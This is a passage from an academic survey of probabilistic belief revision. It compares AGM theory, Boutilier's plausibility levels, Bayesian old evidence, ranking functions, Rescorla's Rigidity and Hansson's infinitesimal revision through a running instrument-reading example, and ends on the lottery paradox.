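Lindström and Rabinowicz point out that a belief set does not determine which probability function to start from, and that revising two functions with the same top by the same sentence can lead to different tops. In their example, Castor and Pollux are certain of exactly the same things, including two independent claims, x and y. Castor also thinks that another claim, which strongly supports x, is very likely but not certain. Pollux has a similar opinion about a claim that strongly supports y. They then learn that x and y are not both true. If both want to keep as many of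 their beliefs as they can, Castor may well keep x and Pollux y.

One could exclude such cases by requiring that any two functions with the same top also share a top after revision. Lindström and Rabinowicz call this the Principle of Top Equivalence. It is consistent with Gärdenfors's postulates, but they reject it because Castor and Pollux both seem reasonable. They consider four other responses.

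The revised belief set could contain only what all the possible results have in common. But then it might not be the belief set of any actual person who started from those certainties, and the operation can violate the AGM postulate of subexpansion.

Another response is to choose one probability function to represent each belief set, though the choice seems arbitrary. Lindström and Rabinowicz take a function Q that gives probability 1 only to logical truths, and represent each belief set by Q conditioned on the sentences in it. They prove that, for belief sets that a finite number of sentences can summarise, any AGM revision then corresponds to a probabilistic revision that satisfies Gärdenfors's postulates. When the new sentence has probability 0, the reasoner first revises her belief set and then conditions Q on the revised set.

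In the instrument example, Q can naturally be read as the researcher's stored prior. If she revises Cn({r}) to Cn({not-r}) and conditions her prior on not-*r*, she gets the probabilities 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.8. In the proof, Q is chosen only for mathematical convenience, but a person who has kept her prior has a reason to use it over other functions.

Lindström and Rabinowicz prefer the remaining two responses, or a combination of them. They would let revision have several permissible results, or treat a belief state as more than a belief set. On the second view, each state has a belief set and a probability function, and two states with the same belief set can respond differently to the same news. They suggest that even a probability function may not capture everything in a belief state. The researcher and her colleague, after conditioning on *r*, illustrate this.

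### Boutilier's ordering of worlds

In *The Probability of a Possibility* (1993), Boutilier builds the extra information into the belief state. Each world has a level of plausibility, as in AGM theory, and a positive weight. The person's present probabilities come only from the most plausible worlds, with their weights rescaled to add up to 1. All other worlds have probability 0 but keep their levels and weights.

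To revise by A, the reasoner finds the most plausible worlds where A is true and rescales their weights:

(P * A)(B) = total weight of the most plausible A-worlds where B is true / total weight of the most plausible A-worlds

If A has positive probability, this method is ordinary conditioning. Boutilier also proves that the full beliefs the method produces always satisfy the AGM postulates, and that every AGM revision operation comes from some model of this kind.

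In the instrument example, the researcher puts the two *r*-worlds on the top level, weighted 4 to 1, and the two not-*r* worlds on the next level, weighted 1 to 4. When she learns not-*r*, she moves to the lower level and gives *h* a probability of 0.2. Her colleague has equal weights on his lower level and gets 0.5. If the researcher had put the world where not-*r* and not-*h* hold on a level above the world where not-*r* and *h* hold, she would have become certain that *h* was false. To give *h* a probability strictly between 0 and 1, she has to keep both worlds on the same level.

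Boutilier's model supplies the function that Gärdenfors's mixture requires, but not the mixing weight. Only the relative weights within a level matter, so doubling every weight on the lower level changes nothing. Boutilier notes that all the weights can be combined into a single probability function for calculations, but he thinks this function has no reasonable intuitive meaning, because it gives full beliefs probabilities below 1. It could have one for the researcher, since if the combined weights are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, they are her prior and also determine the mixing weight.

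Boutilier acknowledges two further gaps. First, the model does not determine the levels and weights after a revision, although he suggests extending his natural revision to cover them. His *On the Revision of Probabilistic Belief States* (1995) handles repeated revision by having each change produce a complete new set of conditional probabilities. The second gap concerns how the lower levels relate to the top one. If A has nothing to do with B or C, a person's present probability for C given B should presumably stay the same when she learns A, even if A had probability 0. The model does not guarantee this, which Boutilier finds unsatisfying in practice.

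### Old evidence and general relativity

Philosophers of science have a use for contraction even when nobody has made a mistake. In Bayesian confirmation theory, evidence E confirms a theory T if P(T | E) is greater than P(T). Clark Glymour noticed that this definition fails for evidence the scientist already knows. If P(E) = 1, then "T and E" has the same probability as T, so:

P(T | E) = P(T and E) / P(E) = P(T)

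The standard example is Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the sun, which advances at a rate that Newton's theory could not explain. Astronomers had known this for decades when Einstein showed in November 1915 that general relativity accounted for it. Einstein had not used the rate to construct his theory. According to *Putting on the Garber Style?* (Howson 2017), practically all physicists regard the perihelion as the most powerful of the theory's three early tests. But Einstein was already certain of the rate, so by the Bayesian definition it could not confirm anything.

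One answer, which Daniel Garber developed from a suggestion of Glymour's, is that the confirmation came from Einstein's discovery in 1915 that his theory implied the figure. Howson agrees that people's confidence almost certainly rose because of this discovery, but he objects that physicists take the motion of Mercury itself to support the theory, and that Garber's answer replaces this astronomical fact with a logical one. The objection seems right if the question is how well the evidence supports the theory, though Garber's account may still better describe what changed Einstein's mind.

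Howson's own earlier reply was to assess the evidence E against a different background. As Suzuki (2005) explains in *The Old Evidence Problem and AGM Theory*, Einstein's probability function P reflects his background information, K. Howson deletes from K everything that depends on E and replaces P with P′, the function that reflects what is left. P′(E) is no longer 1, so E can raise the probability of general relativity.

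Charles Chihara objected that it is unclear what the reduced background and P′ are like. AGM theory helps explain why this objection is serious. Suppose an astronomer deletes only the rate at which the perihelion advances. Her records of the planet's positions may still imply that rate, in which case she must delete some of them too, and logic does not determine which. Even after she decides, many probability functions fit the remaining sentences. Howson maintained in *The 'old evidence' problem* (1991) that Chihara's objections were easy to dissolve.

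Suzuki answers that P′ is the contraction of P by E. He keeps the Bayesian assumptions that a probability function can represent any rational belief state and that evidence confirms a theory by raising its probability, but he gives up the assumption that all rational changes of belief are conditionings. He shows how to construct a contraction function that yields P′, drawing mainly on Gärdenfors and on Wolfgang Spohn, whose ranking functions measure how firmly a person disbelieves what she has ruled out.

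Gärdenfors had already used contraction for a closely related purpose, to define relevance. On the usual definition, a sentence with probability 1 is irrelevant to everything, because conditioning on it has no effect. He proposed contracting by the known sentence first and then checking, among other things, whether adding it back would change any probabilities. By this test, *r* is still relevant to *h* after the researcher becomes certain of *r*, because contraction lowers the probability of *h* from 0.8 to 0.5 and conditioning on *r* raises it again.

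### How strongly does old evidence confirm?

Gärdenfors's postulates are enough to show that the perihelion confirms general relativity, but not how strongly. Suppose P(E) = 1, and let P′ be the mixture of P with weight ε and P * not-E with weight 1 − ε. By recovery, P′(T | E) = P(T). Subtracting P′(T) gives the amount by which the evidence raises the probability of the theory:

P′(T | E) − P′(T) = (1 − ε) × [P(T) − (P * not-E)(T)]

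The second factor is positive if the theory would become less probable if we learned that the evidence was false. When the theory T implies the evidence E, as general relativity implies the figure for Mercury, T must have probability 0 after revision by not-E. The evidence therefore confirms the theory under every contraction that satisfies the postulates, provided that the theory has a positive probability now. This answers part of Chihara's objection, because a person can be unsure which contraction to use and still know that the evidence supports the theory.

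The amount depends on ε. Suppose for illustration that general relativity now has a probability of 0.6.

| Weight ε | Probability of the theory after removing E | Increase from adding E back | Probability of E if the theory is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.04 |

The same scientist could conclude that Mercury's orbit had hardly raised the theory's probability or that it had raised it greatly. When the theory does not imply the evidence, it can even be unclear whether the evidence supports the theory or counts against it. For the researcher, *r* confirms *h* because her revised function gives *h* a probability of only 0.2. For someone with the same present probabilities whose revised function gave *h* 0.9, *r* would count against *h*.

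Comparing the theory's probability given E with its probability given not-E avoids the weight ε, but the resulting measure cannot explain why physicists thought the perihelion so important. The difference, P(T) − (P * not-E)(T), is 0.6 in the example, and it would also be 0.6 for every other known fact that general relativity implies, including facts that Newton's theory explains equally well.

The researcher could take ε from her records, because she once had an opinion about *h* without knowing *r*. Einstein had no such record. Urbain Le Verrier had discovered the anomaly in Mercury's orbit before Einstein was born, so nobody had ever held an opinion about general relativity without knowing about the anomaly. In Einstein's case, contraction therefore means constructing a state of mind that never existed, and there is more than one reasonable way to do that.

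The last column of the table suggests a better basis for choosing the weight. A scientist may be able to judge how likely the observed motion would be under the theories left if general relativity were false. If she puts this probability at 0.05, the weight is about 0.12, and the evidence raises the theory's probability from about 0.07 to 0.6. The contraction is then definite enough to measure confirmation, but only because she has supplied the probability that determines the weight.

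Howson's later solution relies on the same comparison and does not use contraction. *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* quotes a passage showing that by 2017 he had concluded that the subjective Bayesian theory cannot solve the problem. He turned to an objective version, in which probabilities measure how plausible one proposition makes another, regardless of what anyone already knows. General relativity makes the motion of Mercury certain and its only rival makes it extremely unlikely, so the observation strongly favours general relativity.

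## Keeping information about what has probability zero

Gärdenfors's operations need probabilities for worlds that the researcher has excluded, and her current probability function does not include these probabilities. She could look them up in a record of her prior. She could also make them part of her current belief state, so that she is certain of *r* but still gives *h* a probability of 0.2 on the supposition that *r* is false. Several theories use the second method. Three successive messages test these theories: the assistant reports *r*, then says that the reading was not high, then says that it was high after all.

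### Taking conditional probability as basic

The ratio P(h and not-r) / P(not-r) has no value once not-*r* has probability 0. In the 1950s the mathematician Alfréd Rényi and the philosopher Karl Popper avoided this difficulty by reversing the order of definition. They started from two-place functions, in which P(x, a) is the probability of x given a, and treated the ordinary probability of x as its probability given a tautology. Makinson credits the first really successful axioms to a 1940 paper by Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum. The main requirements are these:

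- If a and b are equivalent, then P(x, a) = P(x, b).
- For each fixed a, the values P(x, a) form a probability function that gives a itself probability 1. If a is a contradiction, every sentence gets the value 1 instead.
- P(x and y, a) = P(x, a) × P(y, a and x).

When a has positive probability, the third requirement yields the ratio formula. When a has probability 0, the ratio is undefined, but the two-place function can still have a value. Émile Borel's example is a point chosen at random on the surface of the earth. The probability that it lies exactly on the equator is 0, but most people would say that if it does, the probability that it lies in the western hemisphere is 1/2. One could try to calculate this by taking narrower and narrower bands around the equator, but Makinson notes that the result is 1/2 only if each band has the same width all the way round. Bands that are thicker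 in the west give a higher figure.

The axiom systems differ over which conditions count as hopeless. Popper's axioms allow a reasoner to treat some consistent sentences as she would a contradiction, so that accepting one would commit her to everything. Hosiasson-Lindenbaum reserved this treatment for contradictions, and Makinson shows that her functions are the ones that correspond to AGM revision. Take the belief set K to be the sentences with probability 1, and define revision by:

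K * a = the set of all x for which P(x, a) = 1

This operation satisfies all eight AGM postulates. If there are finitely many worlds, every AGM revision of a consistent belief set also comes from some function of this kind. To construct one, let P(x, a) be the proportion of worlds left open by K * a in which x is true. Other functions would produce the same revision with different probabilities, so the two-place function contains more information than the AGM operation.

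Suppose the researcher is certain of *r* and has such a function. Given a tautology, it assigns the four worlds 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0, and given not-*r* it assigns them 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.8. When the assistant says that the reading was not high, she adopts the second set of figures, so *h* has probability 0.2, as it should.

The trouble comes with the next message. The researcher began with a two-place function and now has a one-place function, which has no values for conditions of probability 0. The usual Bayesian way to obtain a new two-place function after learning b is to add b to every condition:

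P_new(x, a) = P(x, a and b)

After she learns not-*r*, her new probability for *h* given *r* is the old one given "*r* and not-*r*", which is a contradiction, so every sentence gets the value 1. If she also learned *r* by this rule, the same thing happens a step earlier, as soon as she learns not-*r*. Hansson points out that the rule also makes the order of contradictory messages irrelevant, since learning *r* and then not-*r* has the same effect as learning not-*r* and then *r*.

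Makinson attributes the fault to confusing expansion with revision. Adding a and then b to a belief set is the same as adding "a and b", but revising by a and then by b is not the same as revising by "a and b" if b contradicts what the reasoner believes after revising by a. He concludes that there is no unique rule for revising a two-place function, just as the AGM postulates do not determine a unique second revision.

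### Sequences of probability functions

The economists Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel used an ordered list of ordinary probability functions, P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on. The reasoner acts on P₀. If she learns something that has probability 0 under P₀, she conditions the first function in the list that gives it a positive probability. The list is called a lexicographic probability system because earlier functions take absolute priority over later ones, as earlier letters do in alphabetical order.

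For the researcher who is certain of *r*, P₀ assigns the worlds 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0, and P₁ assigns them 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.8. When she learns not-*r*, she adopts P₁, which gives *h* a probability of 0.2. According to Hansson, the standard proposal for the new list is to delete every function that gave the message probability 0 and condition the rest. This leaves only P₁, which gives the third message, *r*, probability 0. If she had used this rule when she first learned *r*, she would have lost all information about not-*r* before the second message.

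So with their standard updates, these two devices let a reasoner give up some beliefs but never a message she has received. Suppose a longer list ranks "not-*r* and not-*h*" above "not-*r* and *h*". The researcher could learn not-*r*, conclude that *h* is false, and then learn that *h* is true, because "not-*r* and *h*" is consistent with both messages. She could not then learn *r*, because it contradicts the first message.

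She could still use a list and avoid this loss by moving the function for the rejected worlds to the end instead of deleting it. The theories that follow all keep the rejected worlds in some similar way.

### Ranking functions

Wolfgang Spohn replaced probabilities with grades of disbelief. Huber's *Ranking Theory* presents Spohn's theory as a solution to AGM theory's problem with repeated revision. A ranking function assigns each world a whole number or infinity. Rank 0 means the reasoner does not disbelieve the world at all, and higher ranks mean firmer disbelief. At least one world has rank 0. The rank of a sentence is the lowest rank of any world where it is true. The reasoner believes a sentence if its negation has a rank above 0.

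Conditional ranks use subtraction where conditional probabilities use division:

rank(x given a) = rank(a and x) − rank(a)

Spohn's update rule is the counterpart of Jeffrey's. When the reasoner learns a, she gives it rank 0, gives not-a some positive rank n, and leaves the ranks conditional on a and on not-a unchanged. The number n measures how firmly she accepts a, much as the new weight does in Jeffrey's rule.

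Suppose the researcher initially disbelieves, with rank 1, the two worlds where the reading and the hypothesis do not match, and accepts each message with firmness 2.

| World | Start | After r | Then not-r | Then r again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r and h | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| r and not-h | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| not-r and h | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| not-r and not-h | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The researcher believes "r and h", then "not-r and not-h", then "r and h" again, and she could continue switching indefinitely. If the assistant says at any point that she looked at the wrong gauge, the researcher can restore the first column by giving both *r* and not-*r* rank 0.

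How firmly she accepts a message affects her later beliefs. Suppose that, after the correction, a separate experiment establishes *h*. In the third column of ranks, "not-*r* and *h*" has rank 1 and "*r* and *h*" has rank 2, so she still accepts the correction. If she had accepted it with firmness 1, the two worlds would have had the same rank and she would have had no opinion about the reading. Natural and lexicographic revision apply a fixed policy in such cases, whereas under Spohn's rule the result depends on the strength of the evidence.

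Ranks are a coarse substitute for probabilities, though. The researcher originally thought *h* and not-*h* both possible given either reading, with odds of 4 to 1. For each reading, she must either give both worlds the same rank, which discards the odds, or give the less probable one a higher rank, which turns a probability of 0.2 into disbelief. The table uses the second option, so she believes from the start that *r* holds if and only if *h* does. If every world started at rank 0, she would have no opinion about *h* after any of the three messages.

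### Keeping one set of conditional probabilities throughout

Rescorla keeps real-valued probabilities and uses mathematics that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933. Kolmogorov treated an event of probability 0 as one of a family, such as the possible answers to the question "Where did the needle stop?" A regular conditional distribution assigns a probability function to each possible answer. If the reasoner averages these functions, weighting each by the probability of its answer, she must get back her unconditional probabilities. The same must hold within any set of answers. This requirement reproduces the ratio formula when there are finitely many answers, each with positive probability. The average becomes an integral when the answers lie on a continuous scale.

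Suppose the needle is equally likely to stop anywhere between 0 and 1, and the researcher wants to know whether a second quantity is in the lower or upper half of its range. If the needle stops at 0.5 or below, the second quantity is equally likely to be in either half. If it stops above 0.5, the lower half is three times as likely as the upper. Her initial probability for the lower half is therefore 0.625. The assistant reports a reading of exactly 0.3, and the probability falls to 0.5. The assistant then corrects the reading to 0.7, and the probability rises to 0.75. Both readings had probability 0 beforehand, so the ratio formula doesn't define either new probability.

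Rescorla points out a gap in this account. Once the researcher is certain that the needle stopped at 0.3, every other position has probability 0 and contributes nothing to the average, so she could attach any function to 0.7 and still satisfy the requirement. He therefore adds a norm called Rigidity, which extends Jeffrey's rigidity condition to answers with probability 0 and so requires her to keep her old function for 0.7. He also proves that keeping the old functions is always consistent. If the function for the learned answer gives that answer probability 1, the old conditional distribution also fits the new unconditional probabilities, so she can use it again for the next message.

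In the instrument example, the answers are *r* and not-*r*, and *h* has probability 0.8 given *r* and 0.2 given not-*r*. After the three messages, her probability for *h* is 0.8, then 0.2, then 0.8 again, and she can go back and forth as often as the assistant does.

A more general version of the norm covers messages that add detail. In Rescorla's example, a rabid dog bites Pierre on his thirty-fifth birthday in nineteenth-century Paris. Pierre knows that rabies is always fatal and becomes certain that he will die before he is 37. A week later he receives Louis Pasteur's new vaccine. He had assigned probability 0 to the existence of an effective vaccine, but his probability of dying given both infection and vaccination was 1/2. His probability of dying is therefore now 1/2. Both messages were true, but the second removed a certainty that the first had produced.

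The method handles evidence about the source less well. If a scientist learns that the assistant who reported a measurement is a pathological liar, she should become less certain of the measurement. That news is neither a different answer to the same question nor a more detailed answer that includes the old one, and Rescorla says that his framework cannot model it. The message about the wrong gauge is similar. If the researcher decides to return *r* to 0.5, she recovers her whole prior by Rigidity, but she needs another source for the figure of 0.5. This weakens Rescorla's criticism of Skyrms, who proposed keeping a record of earlier unconditional probabilities. Rescorla calls this extra information extraneous, which is correct if the new message settles the reading, but the researcher needs it if the message only withdraws the old report.

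### Leaving an infinitesimal chance of error

In a series of papers from 2020 to 2023, Hansson combined Jeffrey's rule with infinitesimals, the positive numbers smaller than every positive real number that some defenders of regularity use. The hyperreal numbers include both the real numbers and infinitesimals, and they obey the same laws of algebra as the real numbers. Every finite hyperreal number is infinitely close to exactly one real number, called its standard part.

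He makes two changes to the standard Bayesian model. A full belief is now any proposition whose probability is 1 or falls short of 1 by at most an infinitesimal. And when a reasoner learns a, she does not give not-a probability 0 but leaves it an infinitesimal weight, δ:

P_new(d) = (1 − δ) × P(d | a) + δ × P(d | not-a)

This is Jeffrey's rule for the partition of a and not-a, with weights 1 − δ and δ. It applies whenever P(a) is strictly between 0 and 1. If P(a) is 0 or 1, the reasoner's probabilities stay the same.

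The propositions that count as full beliefs under this definition still form a belief set. If two propositions have probabilities 1 − δ and 1 − ε, where δ and ε are infinitesimal, their conjunction has a probability of at least 1 − δ − ε, which is also infinitesimally close to 1. With a threshold such as 0.99, two propositions can each meet the threshold while their conjunction falls below it.

*Iterated AGM Revision Based on Probability Revision* (Hansson 2023) illustrates the purpose of the leftover weight with the authorship of *Hamlet*. Someone fully believes that Shakespeare wrote the play, but assigns a probability of δ to his not having written it and δ/2 to Francis Bacon having written it. If she later learns that Shakespeare did not write it, her probability for Bacon becomes (δ/2)/δ, which is 1/2.

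The next table applies the rule to the researcher, with a separate infinitesimal for each message.

| | Prior | After r | Then not-r | Then r again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r and h | 0.4 | 0.8(1 − δ₁) | 0.8δ₂ | 0.8(1 − δ₃) |
| r and not-h | 0.1 | 0.2(1 − δ₁) | 0.2δ₂ | 0.2(1 − δ₃) |
| not-r and h | 0.1 | 0.2δ₁ | 0.2(1 − δ₂) | 0.2δ₃ |
| not-r and not-h | 0.4 | 0.8δ₁ | 0.8(1 − δ₂) | 0.8δ₃ |
| **Probability of h** | 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.6δ₁ | 0.2 + 0.6δ₂ | 0.8 − 0.6δ₃ |
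| **Full belief about the reading** | none | r | not-r | r |

After the first message she fully believes *r* and can reason from it. Her probability for *h* given not-*r* is 0.2δ₁/δ₁, or 0.2, because the infinitesimal cancels. The second message therefore moves her probability for *h* to within an infinitesimal of 0.2, and the third moves it back. Her colleague, who gave the two not-*r* worlds equal probability, would reach 0.5 after the second message by the same calculation.

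The weights also distinguish separate messages from a single combined one. Suppose the assistant reports *r*, an independent experiment then establishes *h*, and the assistant later says that the reading was not high. After the experiment, "not-*r* and *h*" has a probability of roughly δ/4, while "not-*r* and not-*h*" has roughly 4δε, where ε is the weight that the experiment left for not-*h*. A product of two infinitesimals is infinitely smaller than either, so the researcher still fully believes *h* after learning not-*r*. If she had learned "*r* and *h*" as a single message, the correction would have changed her probability for *h* to 0.2, its prior probability given not-*r*, which is right if both claims rested on the assistant's word.

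Skyrms had already suggested using infinitesimals as memories of abandoned possibilities. Hansson notes, however, that Skyrms assumed ordinary conditioning, which, as Skyrms acknowledged, erases these memories. Combining infinitesimals with Jeffrey's rule preserves them.

### The match with AGM revision

Hansson proves that, in a finite language, such a reasoner's full beliefs change almost exactly as AGM theory requires. If her probability function gives 0 only to contradictions, then revising her full beliefs by any consistent sentence satisfies the AGM postulates. Conversely, every AGM revision of a consistent belief set arises from some probability function in this way.

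The exception is contradictory input. An AGM reasoner who hears a contradiction must accept it and so comes to believe every sentence. Under Hansson's rule, she keeps her old beliefs. Hansson considers this an improvement because a reasonable person would ignore an instruction to believe a contradiction, and he seems to be right.

The proof sorts worlds into levels by the order of magnitude of their probabilities. If δ is a first-order infinitesimal, δ² is second-order and infinitely smaller. Worlds with ordinary positive probabilities are on the top level, those with first-order infinitesimal probabilities are on the next, and so on. Conditioning on a divides the probability of each a-world by P(a), which is of the same order as the probabilities of the most probable a-worlds. Those worlds end up with non-infinitesimal probabilities, while the probabilities of a-worlds on lower levels remain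 infinitesimal. The reasoner then fully believes whatever is true in all the a-worlds on the highest level that has any, which is Grove's rule for AGM revision. The proof of the converse starts from an ordering of worlds and assigns a total probability of order δᵏ to the worlds on each level k below the top, and the remaining probability to those on the top level.

If the function also gives 0 to some possible sentence, the match is weaker. The reasoner either accepts the new sentence or keeps her beliefs unchanged, so she still cannot come to accept a possibility whose value is exactly 0.

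The size of δ makes no difference to the full beliefs that result from a single revision, and even δ = 0 would give the same set, but it does matter over a series of revisions. Hansson shows that if every δ is positive, no sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 ever reaches 0 or 1, so the reasoner can always revise again. He also proves that the changes in her full beliefs match an operation on the levels. The worlds where the message is true move up together until the best of them are at the top, and the others move together until the best of them are v levels down, where v is the order of δ. This operation has the same form as Spohn's update, with v as the firmness of the message. Ranks thus keep the orders of magnitude of hyperreal probabilities and discard the ordinary numbers in front of them.

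The full beliefs therefore satisfy close analogues of the four Darwiche–Pearl postulates. Hansson does not claim that this vindicates the postulates, and he cites several published counterexamples to them. These counterexamples also apply to his reasoner. In the party example, the reasoner's probability for Bob's attendance returns to 1/2 when she learns that Alice did not go.

### Where does the extra information come from?

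A critic may say that these theories solve the problem by assuming the answer. The researcher's ordinary probabilities after learning *r* do not include a probability for *h* given not-*r*, but each richer state simply includes one.

In the instrument example, the figure comes from her prior. She always had an opinion about *h* given not-*r*, and she keeps it under the new rules. Rescorla adds that every Bayesian theory has to assume some initial opinions, and that if a quantity is continuous, these must include conditional probabilities that the unconditional ones do not fully determine. This reply is fair if she has such opinions. Pierre's figure of 1/2 is harder to justify, because it requires that, while he was certain there was no vaccine, he already had a view about how well one would work.

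The reply doesn't help someone who has already lost the information. If the researcher conditioned on *r* in the ordinary way and gave not-*r* exactly 0, then under Hansson's rule she leaves her probabilities unchanged when the assistant says not-*r*. His theory keeps this limitation of Jeffrey's rule but changes what a full belief is, so that she can fully believe something without giving its negation probability 0. Rescorla's method can raise a probability from exactly 0, but only by using conditional probabilities that she has kept.

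The prior does not fix the sizes of the infinitesimals, so they have to be specified separately. Suppose the researcher accepts *r* with weight δ left for not-*r*, then accepts *h* from an experiment with weight ε left for not-*h*, and later learns that *r* and *h* are not both true. If δ is infinitely smaller than ε, she keeps *r* and gives up *h*. If ε is infinitely smaller than δ, she keeps *h* and gives up *r*. If they are equal, she gives "*r* and not-*h*" a probability of about 0.8 and "not-*r* and *h*" about 0.2. Before she knows that the two sources conflict, she therefore has to decide how much more she trusts one than the other, or at least have opinions that settle it. Spohn's rule requires the same judgement when she chooses the firmness of each message.

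### Do infinitesimals mean anything psychologically?

Nobody can tell by introspection whether their doubt about an instrument reading is δ or δ². Hansson agrees, and says he is not suggesting that people assign infinitesimal probabilities. He uses infinitesimals because they form a well-understood structure that reproduces interesting patterns in how people change their beliefs. He says a new structure could be built for the purpose, but it would not already be well understood. Spohn, by contrast, avoided infinitesimals in 1986 because he thought the theory behind them too intricate.

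With finitely many worlds, one can do without infinitesimals. The researcher needs only the level of each world and its relative weight within that level. This is close to Boutilier's model, with Spohn's distances between levels added. Hyperreal probabilities also correspond closely to lexicographic lists, because one can multiply the first function in a list by 1, the second by δ, the third by δ² and so on, then add the results. Vann McGee showed that taking the standard part of P(a and b)/P(a) turns a hyperreal function into a two-place one. Several independent devices therefore encode nearly the same information, which suggests that the infinitesimals are a convenience and that the theory does not require anyone to have them in mind.

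They do have consequences for action, however, and some are awkward. The new definition answers two of Roorda's three objections to treating full belief as probability 1, because a person can be slightly less sure of a full belief than of a tautology and can later give it up. But she should still take the bet on Fillmore, which risks a million dollars to win one dollar, because an infinitesimal chance of losing a million is an infinitesimal expected loss and the bet's expected value is therefore still positive.

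Ordinary evidence cannot gradually overturn a full belief either. If the researcher's odds on not-*r* are infinitesimal and a careful colleague's report favours not-*r* by 99 to 1, the new odds are about 99 times an infinitesimal, which is still infinitesimal. They would remain infinitesimal after ten such reports. If not-*r* instead had a probability of 0.05, a single report would raise it to about 0.84. Similarly, if Williamson's reasoner were infinitesimally short of certain that a black ball went into the bag, they would still be infinitesimally short of certain after 10,000 red draws. The theory describes what happens once a reasoner decides to accept a correction, but the calculation does not determine whether to accept it.

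### The charge of temporary relief

Earman argues that infinitesimals and two-place functions offer "only temporary relief". Conditioning creates zeros in a hyperreal function just as in a real-valued one. A reasoner may begin with a two-place function defined for every possible condition, but after one update she needs a new one. Many would fit her current probabilities, and she wants to know which to choose. Earman says that telling her to choose one is empty advice, because choosing one amounts to choosing how to revise on evidence of probability 0.

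The charge succeeds against both devices when the reasoner updates them by conditioning, but it has less force against rules that carry the extra information forward. Rescorla's Rigidity requires her to keep the conditional probabilities she had before the update. This is a principle of minimal change, and Earman lists such principles among the possible Bayesian replies to him. The other options he mentions are to adapt the method to the purpose of the inquiry or to let each person revise as she likes, though he warns that the latter would weaken the hope that people with different opinions will come to agree as evidence accumulates.

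Earman's objection to requiring that all evidence be uncertain also applies to Hansson's rule, which never lets a reasoner learn anything completely. Earman calls the result a "crabbed account of learning from experience". The objection is fair if the leftover doubt is 5 per cent, since the researcher then has to carry it through every later inference. It is much weaker if the doubt is infinitesimal, because she can accept the reading and draw deductive conclusions from it, and she need not take it in a dimmer light. The ban on δ = 0 is still a stipulation. Hansson acknowledges that it rules out full beliefs about contingent matters that the reasoner could never give up, and that one could drop it. The ban seems well motivated for instrument readings and testimony, since people do discover mistakes in both.

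In another attempted repair, Earman puts two-place probabilities into Jeffrey's formula, so that a cell can get a positive weight even if it had probability 0:

P_new(H) = P(H, E₁) × q₁ + P(H, E₂) × q₂ + …

Suppose the researcher is certain of *r* but has kept a probability of 0.2 for *h* given not-*r*. If the second message makes her 95 per cent confident of not-*r*, her probability for *h* becomes 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.23. Earman objects that she will need a new two-place function at the next step, but he allows an exception if none of the new probabilities is zero. Here all four worlds have positive probability again, so she can use Jeffrey's ordinary rule until she next becomes certain of something.

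In some cases a reasoner needs no stored information. Earman describes a quantum measurement whose positive result, together with a standard assumption about additivity, fixes the probabilities of all other measurements, even for someone who had given that result probability 0. Similarly, if the second message in the instrument example were "the reading was not high and the hypothesis is false", only one world would be left, and the researcher would give it probability 1. Most messages leave several worlds open, and then her new opinions depend on what information she has kept, as the final table shows. Its third column gives the probability of *h* after *r* and then not-*r*, starting from her original prior and using each theory's update for both messages.

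| Belief state | What it stores | *h* after *r*, then not-*r* | How many revisions it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probability function | Probabilities of the worlds still open | No value | None that contradicts a full belief |
| Two-place function, standard update | A probability function for each condition | No useful value | Any number, if all the messages are consistent with each other |
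| Lexicographic list, standard update | Probability functions in order of priority | No value | As many as the list covers, if all the messages are consistent with each other |
| Ranking function | A grade of disbelief for each world | No probability; disbelief or no opinion, depending on the initial ranks | Any number, for sentences of finite rank |
| Regular conditional distribution with Rigidity | Present probabilities, and a fixed function for each answer to a question | 0.2 | Any number of new answers to the same question |
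| Hyperreal function with Hansson's rule | Ordinary and infinitesimal probabilities | Infinitesimally above 0.2 | Any number, if δ is always positive and the sentence does not start at exactly 0 |

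## Deriving plain beliefs from probabilities below one

Hansson allows a full belief to have a probability infinitesimally below 1. A plain belief is a proposition that someone accepts and reasons from while admitting some doubt about it, and its probability can be below 1 by a non-infinitesimal amount. A researcher with plain beliefs never has to exclude any worlds, so she needs neither infinitesimals nor stored probabilities for excluded worlds.

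Suppose the researcher accepts any proposition with a probability of at least 0.92 and makes the same Jeffrey updates as before. She accepts *r* when the first report raises its probability to 0.95, accepts not-*r* if a correction lowers it to 0.05, and accepts neither if news of the wrong gauge returns it to 0.5.

Roorda's three objections to treating belief as probability 1 also do not apply to beliefs of this kind, including the one about the Fillmore bet, which using infinitesimals did not resolve. Someone who believes with probability 0.99 that Fillmore was president can sensibly refuse to risk a million dollars to win one dollar.

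### The lottery paradox

Under the Lockean rule, a person accepts every proposition whose probability reaches a fixed threshold. In 1961 Henry Kyburg showed that this rule can lead to contradictions. Suppose a fair lottery has 100 tickets, exactly one of which will win. Each ticket has a probability of 0.99 of losing, so at a threshold of 0.92 a person accepts that each ticket will lose. She also accepts that one of them will win, and these 101 beliefs cannot all be true. *Probabilistic Stability* (Mierzewski 2018) gives the general condition, which is that a lottery with n tickets produces the contradiction at every threshold below (n − 1)/n. Raising the threshold to 0.999 therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the contradiction returns in any lottery with more than 1,000 tickets. A threshold of 1 brings back beliefs that no conditioning can remove.

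The same fault can appear without a lottery. After the assistant's report, *r* has a probability of 0.95, "if *r* then *h*" has 0.81, and "*r* and *h*" has 0.76. At a threshold of 0.8, the researcher accepts the first two sentences but not the third, which follows from them. Her accepted sentences are then not a belief set, so AGM theory does not apply to them. At a threshold of 0.92, she accepts only *r* and what follows from it, so her accepted sentences happen to form a belief set. Kyburg allowed people to accept two claims without accepting their conjunction. This keeps the Lockean rule but has a serious drawback, because the main reason for having plain beliefs is to draw conclusions from them together.

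### Accepting the most probable worlds

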